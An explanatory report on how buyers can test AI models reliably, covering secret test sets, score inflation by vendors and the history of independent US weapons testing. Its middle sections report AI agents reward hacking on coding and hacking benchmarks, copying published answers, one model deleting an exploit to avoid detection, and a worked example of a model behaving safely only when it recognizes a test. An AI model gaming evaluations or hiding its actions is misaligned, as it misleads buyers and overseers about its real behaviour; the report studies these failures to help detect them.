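A buyer can publish its method while keeping its questions secret. The benefits agency could publish its definition of a leak, the limit of four leaks in 913 letters, the settings it uses and a few dozen sample letters with the names changed. Vendors would know what to work on, and the samples might reveal a confusion like the one about legal guardians before a vendor lost a contract over it. After the test, the agency could publish the name and version of each model, the date and the number of leaks. NIST's evaluation program already works much like this.

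Outsiders would still have to trust the agency's handling of the secret letters. Accreditation can help: an independent body checks that a laboratory is competent and has no stake in the result, and the laboratory can then see the letters under a confidentiality agreement. A vendor that thinks it failed unfairly could ask a second accredited laboratory to inspect the letters and repeat the test. But giving more laboratories access makes a leak more likely. If each laboratory has a 2% chance of leaking the letters in a given year, the chance that at least one of five does so is almost 10%. Two or three laboratories are probably enough for a test that only needs an occasional second opinion.

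Classified tests need assessors with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department designate several federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These centers are institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term research for the government. According to the paper, the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. Under the proposal, federal agencies would still make the final decision.

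These centers already have the secure buildings and technical staff that a good assessor needs. Because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They are less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing who checks the work of one of its own agencies. An extra assessment also takes time, which matters when the government has a model for only 30 days. The arrangement would probably catch technical mistakes, but it would do less for a bank or a hospital because they still couldn't see the result.

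The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing them would be much easier than declassifying a benchmark, and would at least let a hospital find out whether it might qualify for early access to a model.

Testers can also publish questions they no longer use. If the benefits agency draws 913 new letters for each test and tests four times a year, it uses 3,652 of the 20,000 suitable letters it receives, so it can release each set after the test, with personal details replaced. Researchers could then look for mislabeled letters and tell the agency whether past verdicts were fair. The correction would come too late for a vendor that had already lost the contract, but the agency could fix the next test.

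This works best when new questions are easy to produce. The agency receives its questions in the mail, while replacing a hacking test may take weeks of expert work. Testers could publish a software flaw once companies had repaired it and customers had installed the repair. They might never be able to publish a question about making a pathogen, and on those risks most buyers will have to trust someone with a security clearance.

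## How vendors raise scores without making models safer

Once the benefits agency announces its limit of four leaks in 913 letters, vendors that want the contract will assign engineers to meet it. The agency hopes they will do this by fixing the assistant, but it awards the contract based on the score, and some ways of raising the score cost less than fixing the assistant.

A few of these methods are fraud, but others are normal business practice or accidents the vendor may not know about. Nearly all the public evidence comes from capability benchmarks, especially coding tests, on which developers have competed for years. There is much less evidence about safety tests, probably because few sales have depended on them so far.

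### How payment for a score redirects work

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) try to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. One reason is that most jobs consist of several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If only the measured tasks earn a bonus, workers give up bonus pay whenever they spend time on the others, so they shift time toward the measured tasks. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to neglect material the exam doesn't cover.

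Suppose a vendor has 12 engineer-months to spend on preventing leaks, and claimants contact the agency by letter and by online chat. In either channel, each of the first six months of work prevents 20 leaks a year. Each later month prevents only 5, because the engineers fix the easy problems first. Under a flat fee, the vendor splits the work evenly and prevents 240 leaks a year. Then the agency starts paying according to the letter test, and the vendor moves all 12 months to letters. It now prevents 150 leaks in letters, up from 120, but none in chat, so its test result improves while the total number of leaks prevented falls from 240 to 150.

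The vendor hasn't cheated, and the test is accurate. The agency could fix the problem by testing chat too, or it could make less of the payment depend on the score, as an employer does by paying a fixed wage. But the second option is hard to apply to a pass-or-fail condition, because a vendor that narrowly fails loses the whole contract.

The agency also needs to test whether the assistant is useful, because an assistant that refused to help with every letter would meet the agency's requirement by never leaking anything.

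The vendor's engineers might also find ways to raise the score without preventing any leaks. If one month of that work is enough to pass, the vendor can save the other 11 months.

### Entering many versions and reporting the best

A model that leaks on 1% of letters has only about a 5% chance of getting through the 299-letter test without a leak. But if its vendor gets ten independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

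1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 27 tries, the chance of passing at least once by luck is about 75%. The vendor could make a trivial change each time and present the result as a new version. If the agency reused the same letters, the tries would not be independent, since versions of one model tend to fail on the same cases. The vendor would then gain less from luck, but it would have ten chances to learn what was in the test.

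Large developers have entered many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare anonymous answers from two of them and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers also collected comparisons from the site to identify models that developers were testing privately, and found 27 versions from Meta in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A developer could release the version that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

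Singh and colleagues then tried the method. They entered two identical copies of a model without telling the site, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed that Cohere had submitted models.

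LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It estimated that a developer that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much larger gains, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

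LMArena is right that the gain depends on how much the scores vary, and that Singh and colleagues chose the variation in their simulation. The best of ten entries scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the gain is about 8 points, and with 60 it is about 90. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply missed the main issue, which was that developers could test dozens of versions and keep the losing scores private.

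New votes can correct a lucky rating on a leaderboard, but the benefits agency buys an assistant once and may keep it for years, so it needs to catch a lucky result before it signs. It could require the winner to pass a second test on new letters. A model with a 1% leak rate that passed on one of its ten tries would have only a 5% chance of passing again, which cuts its overall chance from 40% to 2%. The agency could also register every entry beforehand and publish every result. Ten entries from a vendor with a 1% leak rate would produce about 30 leaks in 2,990 letters, and that total would show that the one clean result was luck.

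Making the test longer works less well. To keep the chance of a false pass at 5% over ten tries, the agency would have to demand 525 letters without a leak. For an honest vendor that entered a good model with a 0.2% leak rate once, the chance of passing would fall from 55% to 35%.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish all scores permanently and suggested a limit of three private versions per developer at a time. LMArena agreed to the milder step of marking a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

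Choosing the best of several versions is an ordinary part of product development, and customers may get a better product if the versions really differ. The vendor misleads customers if it reports the best version's score without saying how many others it tested and rejected.

### Training on the test

A developer that tests many versions on Chatbot Arena also gets more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that another language model grades ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how the Arena's human voters would react. The result still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving much in general.

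Contamination is more direct, because the test's own questions or answers end up in the training data. Researchers knew about this problem in ordinary language tests long before AI agents wrote software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) cites five earlier studies of it.

Training can inflate a model's test scores without anyone deciding to cheat. SWE-bench's problems, for example, come from public software projects, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and in 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Less than two years later, it stopped reporting scores on this set and urged other developers to do the same.

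OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce either the original programmers' fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one case GPT-5.2 recited the fix after seeing only a snippet of the problem. This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained as a result.

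OpenAI had at least six engineers check each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that an earlier model often failed. They found that 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had serious faults that made it very hard or impossible for a correct solution to pass the tests. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem never mentioned. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026. A model with that score fails 15 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those passes could be good guesses, but the model could also have seen the answers. Models did become much better at programming over this period, but the last few points of the score are a poor measure of how much they improved.

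AI agents can now contaminate a model too. In PostTrainBench, agents train other models. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that auditors ruled the agent had cheated in 11 of 90 runs, either by putting test items in the training data or by using a model the rules didn't allow. Developers increasingly let agents do their research, so a company could train on a buyer's test without any employee choosing to.

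This evidence covers only capability scores, but a privacy test built from public examples would have the same weakness. If the benefits agency publishes its old letters, it can look for contamination by comparing an assistant's results on those letters with its results on new ones. Suppose the assistant leaks once on 913 published letters and 12 times on 913 new ones. If the two sets were equally hard for the assistant, a gap at least this large in the published letters' favor would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 500 comparisons. With a gap that unlikely, the agency should ignore the score on the published letters.

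Keeping the questions secret, as NIST does in its face recognition tests, prevents most contamination. For material that has to be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unusual text that developers can search for when removing tests from their training data. A canary only helps if the developer looks for it, so the agency shouldn't rely on one for a test that decides a contract.

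### Entering a special version

When Meta released Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models, in April 2025, a version of it was in second place on Chatbot Arena, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Meta had released a different version. Its fine print described the Arena entry as an "experimental chat version" optimized for conversation, according to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database. The released version ranked 32nd once the site added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

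LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model, and it changed its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's earlier rules hadn't specifically forbidden custom models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". A Meta vice president, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on benchmarks.

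Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving to start his own company, but he was a senior insider and his account fits what outsiders had already found, so it is good evidence that Meta's published scores misled people. It doesn't establish that Meta broke the leaderboard's rules, and Meta had disclosed the special version, though only in fine print.

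Volkswagen installed hidden software in its diesel cars that turned the emissions controls on fully only during an official test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty over about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

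The official test was public, standardized and easy to repeat, but repeating it in a laboratory would have produced the same false pass every time. The affected cars went back to the 2009 model year, yet regulators did not accuse Volkswagen until September 2015. The cheating came to light after a nonprofit group commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesel cars on the road as well as in the laboratory. Their results prompted regulators to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the scheme after they demanded an explanation, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB. The EPA then told carmakers it would add new checks for software that cheats emissions tests, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports.

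A vendor can legitimately make a special version if the buyer wants one. The benefits agency may be happy with a model tuned for claimants' letters, as long as it receives the model it tested. To check that it did, the agency can run some new letters through the assistant its staff use every day, without telling the vendor. It could also have an employee open an ordinary commercial account and try the same letters there, with the names changed. If the commercial product leaks far more often, other customers shouldn't rely on the agency's test result.

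### Exploiting mistakes in the scoring

A model can also get credit for work it hasn't done. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it has become a serious problem in tests of AI agents, which can open files and run commands. In a typical coding test, the agent receives a copy of a software project as it was before programmers fixed a bug. If the test's designers accidentally leave the project's later history in the copy, the agent can look up the fix instead of working it out.

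In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI investigated how often this happens. They used language models to review 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had got around the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that the workaround was relevant to its grade.

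On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the violation rates changed dramatically from one model to the next:

| Developer | Model | Share of compared tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The models did not all run under the same conditions, so small differences in the table mean little. But the high rates are believable. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites another audit, which attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's passes on the benchmark to copying from the project history. Luo and colleagues report much lower rates, from about 1% to 13%, on a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. A model's rate therefore depends heavily on how many opportunities to cheat the test leaves.

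Fable 5.1 cheated less than Fable 5 and scored lower. It passed 13 fewer tasks, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. A buyer who compared only the scores would have chosen Fable 5, even though it cheated more.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called BenchJack that searches benchmarks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. It found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. These were deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how often models cheat on the same benchmarks in normal use. But they show that a buyer can't assume a model with a high score on a well-known test solved the tasks.

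Some tests also contain honest mistakes. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The top score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions.

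A vendor may benefit from inflated scores without planning to. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models from Anthropic and several Chinese developers 20 difficult programming tasks after removing the answers and blocking internet access. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned to do this from training exercises that accidentally contained the answers. The study may overstate the problem somewhat, because its most serious category includes actions that an honest programmer might also take, such as listing the installed software packages. But if Gui is right, a developer can train a model to cheat by accidentally leaving answers in its training exercises.

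Cheating on a safety test can hurt the vendor. *Every Model Cheats* reports that CAISI caught agents searching the internet for the answers to Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Another audit found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs had relied on published answers or on overwriting the tests. These runs made the models look more dangerous than they had proved to be. Buyers should worry more about tests that reject correct work, because they can make a dangerous model look safe. If a hacking test had the kind of fault that OpenAI found in the coding benchmarks, it could record a successful attack as a failure. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

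The buyer usually can't detect any of this from the score, so it needs the full record of what the agent did. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, used language models to read every run, and people then checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands. It counted both failed and successful attempts. But reviewers can disagree about what counts as cheating. When two members of Luo's team independently labeled 39 runs as legitimate or not, they disagreed on five, and the same person was stricter each time.

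Test designers can also fix the flaws that let agents cheat, though this takes more than one round of repairs. Luo and colleagues repaired tasks from two benchmarks and found that after they blocked the way an agent had reached an answer, the same answer could still be available another way. They therefore ran new attempts after each repair and reviewed them. None of the attempts they evaluated got around the final repairs. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to repeatedly find and fix flaws, and reduced the share of tasks it could cheat on from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks. Other benchmarks had design flaws too fundamental to repair this way.

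Hiding the scoring program from the agent may also help. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 30.4% of its runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because the scoring was visible on the first.

These tricks are less of a risk for the benefits agency, because its assistant only drafts letters and human reviewers grade them. If the agency switches to an automated grader, the vendor shouldn't be able to train the assistant against it, because the assistant could learn to avoid only the leaks the grader catches. Each time the model changes, the agency should have people label some of the new model's drafts, since the grader's old error rate may no longer apply.

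### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because test questions often look different from real requests. They may be unusually neat, for instance, or involve a company that doesn't exist.

Gui found that some models could recognize that they were in a benchmark and kept looking for the hidden answer anyway. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic has documented a case in which its Mythos Preview model deleted an exploit after using it, to avoid detection. In both examples, models tried to complete a task by improper means. The examples suggest that a model can take its circumstances into account, but they don't show that a model behaved safely in a safety test because it recognized that it was being watched.

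If a model did so, it could easily pass the benefits agency's test. Suppose the assistant leaks on 0.1% of letters when it recognizes a test and on 3% when it doesn't. If it recognizes 90% of the test letters, its leak rate in the test will be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%

The model would then have about a 71% chance of passing the 913-letter test. In daily use, where nothing signaled a test, it would leak at three times the agency's limit. Adding more letters of the same kind would make the agency more certain of the wrong number.

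Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers could search it for signs that the model recognizes a test. But models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal, so a model that often mentions being tested may only be revealing more than one that never does. For the same reason, the *OWE-Bench* auditors counted exploits without requiring a written statement of intent. Penalizing models for mentioning tests would also give developers a reason to train them not to, which could leave the behavior unchanged and harder to detect.

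Making the test look like normal work is safer. The benefits agency can mix its test letters into the day's mail, so they reach the assistant through the same system and in the same format as everything else. It can then compare the results with an audit of ordinary drafts. A large gap would be a good reason to stop relying on the score. It wouldn't prove that the assistant had recognized the test, since the test letters might just have been easier.

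Proving deceit would be much harder than it was with Volkswagen. Investigators could examine the carmaker's software, but a model that behaves differently in tests may contain no deliberately written rule for doing so, and its developer may be as surprised as the buyer. The agency can avoid arguing about intent by defining failure in the contract. The contract could count it as a failed test, whatever the cause, if the assistant leaks on more than 1% of comparable letters in daily use, measured over enough letters to rule out bad luck.

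This works because the agency receives thousands of real letters and can check what the assistant did with them. Nobody has a comparable sample of requests for help with a biological weapon, so a buyer can't check a test for that danger in the same way.

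## What independent weapons testing changed

Even if the vendor is completely honest, the benefits agency could get a wrong answer from a good test if the managers who chose the assistant ran it. They have promised the assistant to their staff and want it to pass. The US military had the same problem with new weapons. In 1983 Congress tried to solve it by creating a testing office outside the control of the officials who buy weapons.

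### Separating testers from buyers

The Pentagon distinguishes two kinds of test. Developmental tests check whether a weapon meets its technical specifications, usually under controlled conditions. Operational tests check whether ordinary troops can use it successfully in something like combat.

In 1970 an expert panel warned that evaluations lose objectivity when the developer controls them, as Hutchison (2014) recounts in *What Happened to DT&E?* Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard told the Army, Navy and Air Force to separate their operational testers from the commands that developed weapons. But he put the Pentagon's own overseer of testing under its chief acquisition official, whose job was to get weapons built. The Pentagon moved operational testing out of that official's organization in 1977 and back in 1978.

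In 1983, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that many new weapons were still reaching the troops "without having fully demonstrated their capabilities under representative combat conditions". POGO, a watchdog group whose predecessor campaigned for the reform, cites this finding in *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*. It also reports that the Pentagon's deputy inspector general told Congress that testers relied too heavily on the contractors whose weapons they were testing. Senior Pentagon officials opposed a bill to create an independent director of testing, but the Senate approved it 91 to 5.

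The law created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, an abbreviation also used for the director's office). Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can remove the director, but must tell Congress the reasons for the removal. The director is independent of the Pentagon's acquisition officials, can see any test record in the department and can send observers to any operational test. The director reports to Congress every year and must provide an unclassified version if the report is classified.

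The Army, Navy and Air Force still run most of the tests themselves. DOT&E approves their plans beforehand, analyzes the data and gives its own opinion of the weapon.

In 1989 Congress added a rule that a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate initial production, a limited early run, until its initial operational testing "is completed", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. The rule doesn't require the weapon to pass.

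### The Sergeant York gun

The new office's first big case was the Sergeant York, an Army gun meant to protect troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. It had two radar-directed 40-millimeter cannons on a tank chassis, and the Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion.

GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes the Army's plan to field the gun quickly, in six and a half years, by using proven parts, leaving the contractors mostly alone and postponing much of the testing until after production began. Ford Aerospace won the contract in 1981. The contract gave the Army three options to buy guns at fixed prices, each with a calendar deadline that did not depend on how well the gun worked. GAO found that the good prices pressured officials to keep buying despite serious technical problems.

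Early tests of the Sergeant York gun could not have revealed much. In 1983 Army testers had one prototype for 11 days and did not fire live ammunition at aerial targets because they lacked suitable drones, according to DOT&E's *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* reports that the contractor and the Army's project manager ran some of the reliability tests together, while the Army canceled tests that its independent agencies would have run. Denny Smith, an Oregon congressman, accused the Army of faking the results of some later tests, including ones in which the target drones carried radar reflectors, according to Defense Media Network.

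In 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger stopped further purchases and ordered a $54 million series of realistic tests. In developmental tests, which ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, or 87%. It then went through operational tests that DOT&E monitored. The Army concluded that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it would replace. DOT&E concluded from the same tests that the gun was only marginally better than other available weapons, ineffective at air defense and too often out of service.

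Weinberger accepted DOT&E's view and canceled the DIVAD gun program in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. The Pentagon had already paid $1.8 billion, according to Time. Weinberger said stopping would save $3 billion (*DIVAD gun gets the axe*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1985).

The contract's warranty would not have helped much. Ford had to pay to fix any failure to meet the specifications, but it had promised nothing about performance in battle. An AI vendor could be in the same position if its contract required a benchmark score and said nothing about how the assistant performs with the agency's own staff.

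Some people thought the operational test was unfair. According to Stars and Stripes (1985), the Army had argued that Soviet helicopter pilots could not hit anything from six kilometers away in battle, especially in Europe, with its hills and frequent clouds. Pentagon officials overruled the Army, and in the test, pilots playing Russians hovered up to six kilometers away and destroyed the forces that the gun was protecting. Weinberger gave the gun's failure to hit distant helicopters as a major reason for canceling it. If the Army was right, the gun was canceled partly because it couldn't handle an attack that would seldom have happened. But the gun was also unreliable, and testing it at a shorter range wouldn't have changed that.

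DOT&E was probably only one reason for the cancellation. GAO had urged caution since 1980, and Congress had said it would release more money only if Weinberger certified that the gun met its contract specifications. Still, without DOT&E, Weinberger would have had only the Army's favorable report on the operational tests.

Senior Army officials told Weinberger that abruptly halting the Sgt. York program would be uneconomic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986), which described scrap heaps of parts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ford may not have suffered much either. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (1989) reported that the settlement would trim the company's losses on the project and that Weinberger "apparently did Ford a favor". A buyer that relies on the threat of cancellation should check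 how much its contract would make suppliers lose.

### Shooting at the Bradley

The Bradley is an armored vehicle that carries infantry into battle. Its early problems helped persuade Congress to create DOT&E, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). A separate dispute began in the mid-1980s over how to find out what would happen to the crew if an enemy hit the vehicle.

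Some Pentagon officials wanted to fire real antitank weapons at a vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition. Others preferred to test parts separately and use computer models to predict the damage, a much cheaper approach. In *Live Fire Testing* (1987), GAO traced long delays in a related test program to this disagreement and doubted that technical solutions alone could settle it.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) found that the Army had fired at Bradleys under conditions that favored the vehicle, and that the Army's report said nothing about expected casualties. The official monitoring the tests reported that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. He also thought the ammunition stored inside was a major hazard to the crew. GAO reported in November 1986 that the Army had begun a second round of tests that March but suspended it because of a disagreement with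 the Pentagon.

Congress then required realistic live-fire tests of new weapons before they could go beyond low-rate production. GAO found that tests on fully loaded vehicles had already produced several surprises that other methods might have missed. However, the tests generally used too few shots to give statistically reliable results. Acceptance sampling would require 299 trials without a failure to support a 1% limit on the failure rate, which was impractical with loaded Bradleys.

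A small realistic test can still be worth running to find faults. If a hidden fault shows up in 20% of realistic trials, ten trials have an 89% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). They would give only a rough idea of how often it happens, but engineers don't need a precise rate to start fixing it.

The Army decided to move the ammunition inside the Bradley because of the test results, according to GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987). GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists other improvements, including more armor, turret liners to protect the crew from flying debris, and changes to the fire extinguishers. Crews in the 1991 Gulf War praised the Bradley's overall performance, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), but their praise doesn't show how many lives the changes saved.

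### A study of 13 weapons

The best evidence on DOT&E's influence is GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997). GAO studied 13 weapons, from a portable missile to an assault ship, between June 1996 and March 1997. Its staff interviewed 12 DOT&E officers and 27 officers from the services' testing agencies responsible for these weapons. They checked the interviews against test plans, reports and letters where possible.

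GAO looked for five kinds of change that DOT&E had advocated or made easier:

| Change | Weapons affected, out of 13 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More realistic tests | 9 | Ordinary ship crews operated the Tomahawk cruise missile system |
| More tests | 8 | The Navy agreed to five flight tests of a missile after planning only two safety flights |
| Better data or analysis | 7 | Air Force staff took over extracting radar data from the contractor |
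| Further tests after the main production decision | 6 | The F-22 fighter's test plan added a later trial with a new guided bomb |
| A different conclusion from the service's | 5 | DOT&E judged the M1A2 tank unsuitable after Army testers had approved it |

The Javelin is an antitank missile that a soldier can carry. The Army had made more than 50 design changes since its operational test in 1993, and it argued that technical tests were enough to show that the new version was ready. It planned to wait until 1998 for another operational test, more than a year after full production began. DOT&E insisted on an operational test before full production. It also required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them, in case handling damaged them.

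When the soldiers pulled the trigger, some of the missiles they had carried did not leave the launch tube. The Army traced the failure to a badly designed external pin and wiring harness, which it redesigned. A laboratory test of a missile fresh from its crate could easily have missed the fault. While planning the test, DOT&E also discovered that the Army had never written tactics for using the Javelin, and the Army then wrote some.

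The Air Force wanted to use the C-17, a transport plane, to drop large numbers of paratroopers. The planes have to fly close together to get a brigade on the ground quickly. The Air Force saw no need to test this before deciding on full production, but DOT&E insisted. The tests showed that turbulence behind each plane could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse, which could seriously injure or kill the paratroopers.

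When GAO published its study, the Army had not approved mass drops from C-17s in close formation. A rule keeping the planes 5.5 minutes apart meant that a brigade drop took about two and a half hours, while the Army was considering a requirement of about 30 minutes. Commanders learned about the danger from a test instead of a wartime accident, although the test didn't fix the plane and the Pentagon approved full production anyway.

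DOT&E's work on the Apache helicopter showed that the new model, the AH-64D, was a big improvement on the AH-64A. When the Army planned its tests of the AH-64D, DOT&E made it put a company of AH-64As through the same gunnery trials and mock battles. The new helicopters made 300 successful attacks, compared with 75 for the older ones, and were about eight times as likely to survive. The older helicopters hit their own side 34 times, and the new ones never did. Without this comparison, the Army would have had trouble telling how much of the new model's success was due to easy conditions.

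DOT&E also insisted on strong air defenses in the mock battles. Those defenses exposed a weakness in the AH-64D version without the new radar, so the Army had to reconsider how many of each version to buy.

The M1A2 tank is probably the best evidence that an unfavorable report can change the product. In its 1993 test, the turret moved without a command, hot surfaces burned people and the machine gun fired by accident. Army testers still thought the tank suitable. DOT&E disagreed, and the defense secretary required further tests that the Army considered unnecessary. When those began in 1995, the turret moved by itself again. The Army suspended the tests and changed the design, and the safety problems were gone when testing resumed in July 1996.

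The Pentagon had meanwhile approved full production of the tank despite DOT&E's report. It did the same for the C-17 and for Joint STARS, a radar plane that had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria and needed more testing on the other 53. DOT&E's tests often fell short of a procurement-grade evaluation because officials could read an unfavorable report and buy the weapon anyway.

### What the 1997 study could not measure

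GAO deliberately chose weapons that DOT&E and the services' main testing agencies said DOT&E had affected, so the table doesn't show that DOT&E makes tests more realistic for 9 in every 13 weapons. DOT&E was overseeing about 200 programs at the time and may have made little difference to many of them.

The study also had no comparison group of similar weapons that DOT&E did not oversee. Without DOT&E, the Army might have found the Javelin fault itself in 1998, after building a year's worth of missiles, or learned about it from soldiers in combat. GAO could describe what happened after DOT&E intervened, but it had to rely on the people involved to judge what would have happened otherwise.

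GAO said its methods weren't rigorous enough to show whether the extra tests were worth their cost. POGO nevertheless cites the study as concluding that operational testing saves money and time. That may well be true, but the study doesn't establish it. GAO had also taken a side before the study, when it opposed a 1994 proposal to reduce DOT&E's authority.

For AI buyers, the most important gap in the evidence concerns deterrence. A contractor that expects a hard, realistic test may design a better weapon from the start, and a developer might do the same with a model. GAO could not determine whether, or how much, DOT&E had this effect. The cases are good evidence that independent testers find faults and that buyers can then get some of them fixed, but much weaker evidence that suppliers change their plans before testing.

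### The complaint about cost and delay

The services complained to GAO that DOT&E demanded tests they didn't need or couldn't afford. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel had said the office promoted unnecessary oversight and asked for too much detail in reports. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but "burdensome", and that narrowing its scope might make some sense.

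A program manager has to worry about performance, cost and schedule, while DOT&E is responsible only for testing performance. DOT&E may ask for too many tests because delays don't count against it, and a manager who is already late may ask for too few.

Suppose a test would cost $30 million, including the delay. The tester thinks there is a 10% chance of a fault that would cost $50 million to fix now and $500 million after full production. Finding it early would save $450 million, so the test is worth $45 million on average and the Pentagon should run it. The manager thinks the chance is only 5%, which makes the test worth $22.5 million, less than it costs. Both are being reasonable, and the Pentagon may not find out who was right unless it runs the test.

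J. Michael Gilmore, a former head of DOT&E, said that the facts "simply don't support" the claim that testers add billions to the cost of weapons, according to POGO. He listed more than a dozen programs in which testers had found serious problems early enough to fix. One was the P-8A, a Navy plane for hunting submarines. The Navy had proposed to test whether the plane could fly a certain distance with a certain load. DOT&E insisted on testing whether it could find submarines, and found that it was not effective at searching wide areas for them. Gilmore and POGO were both defending the office, but it's hard to object to testing a plane on its main mission.

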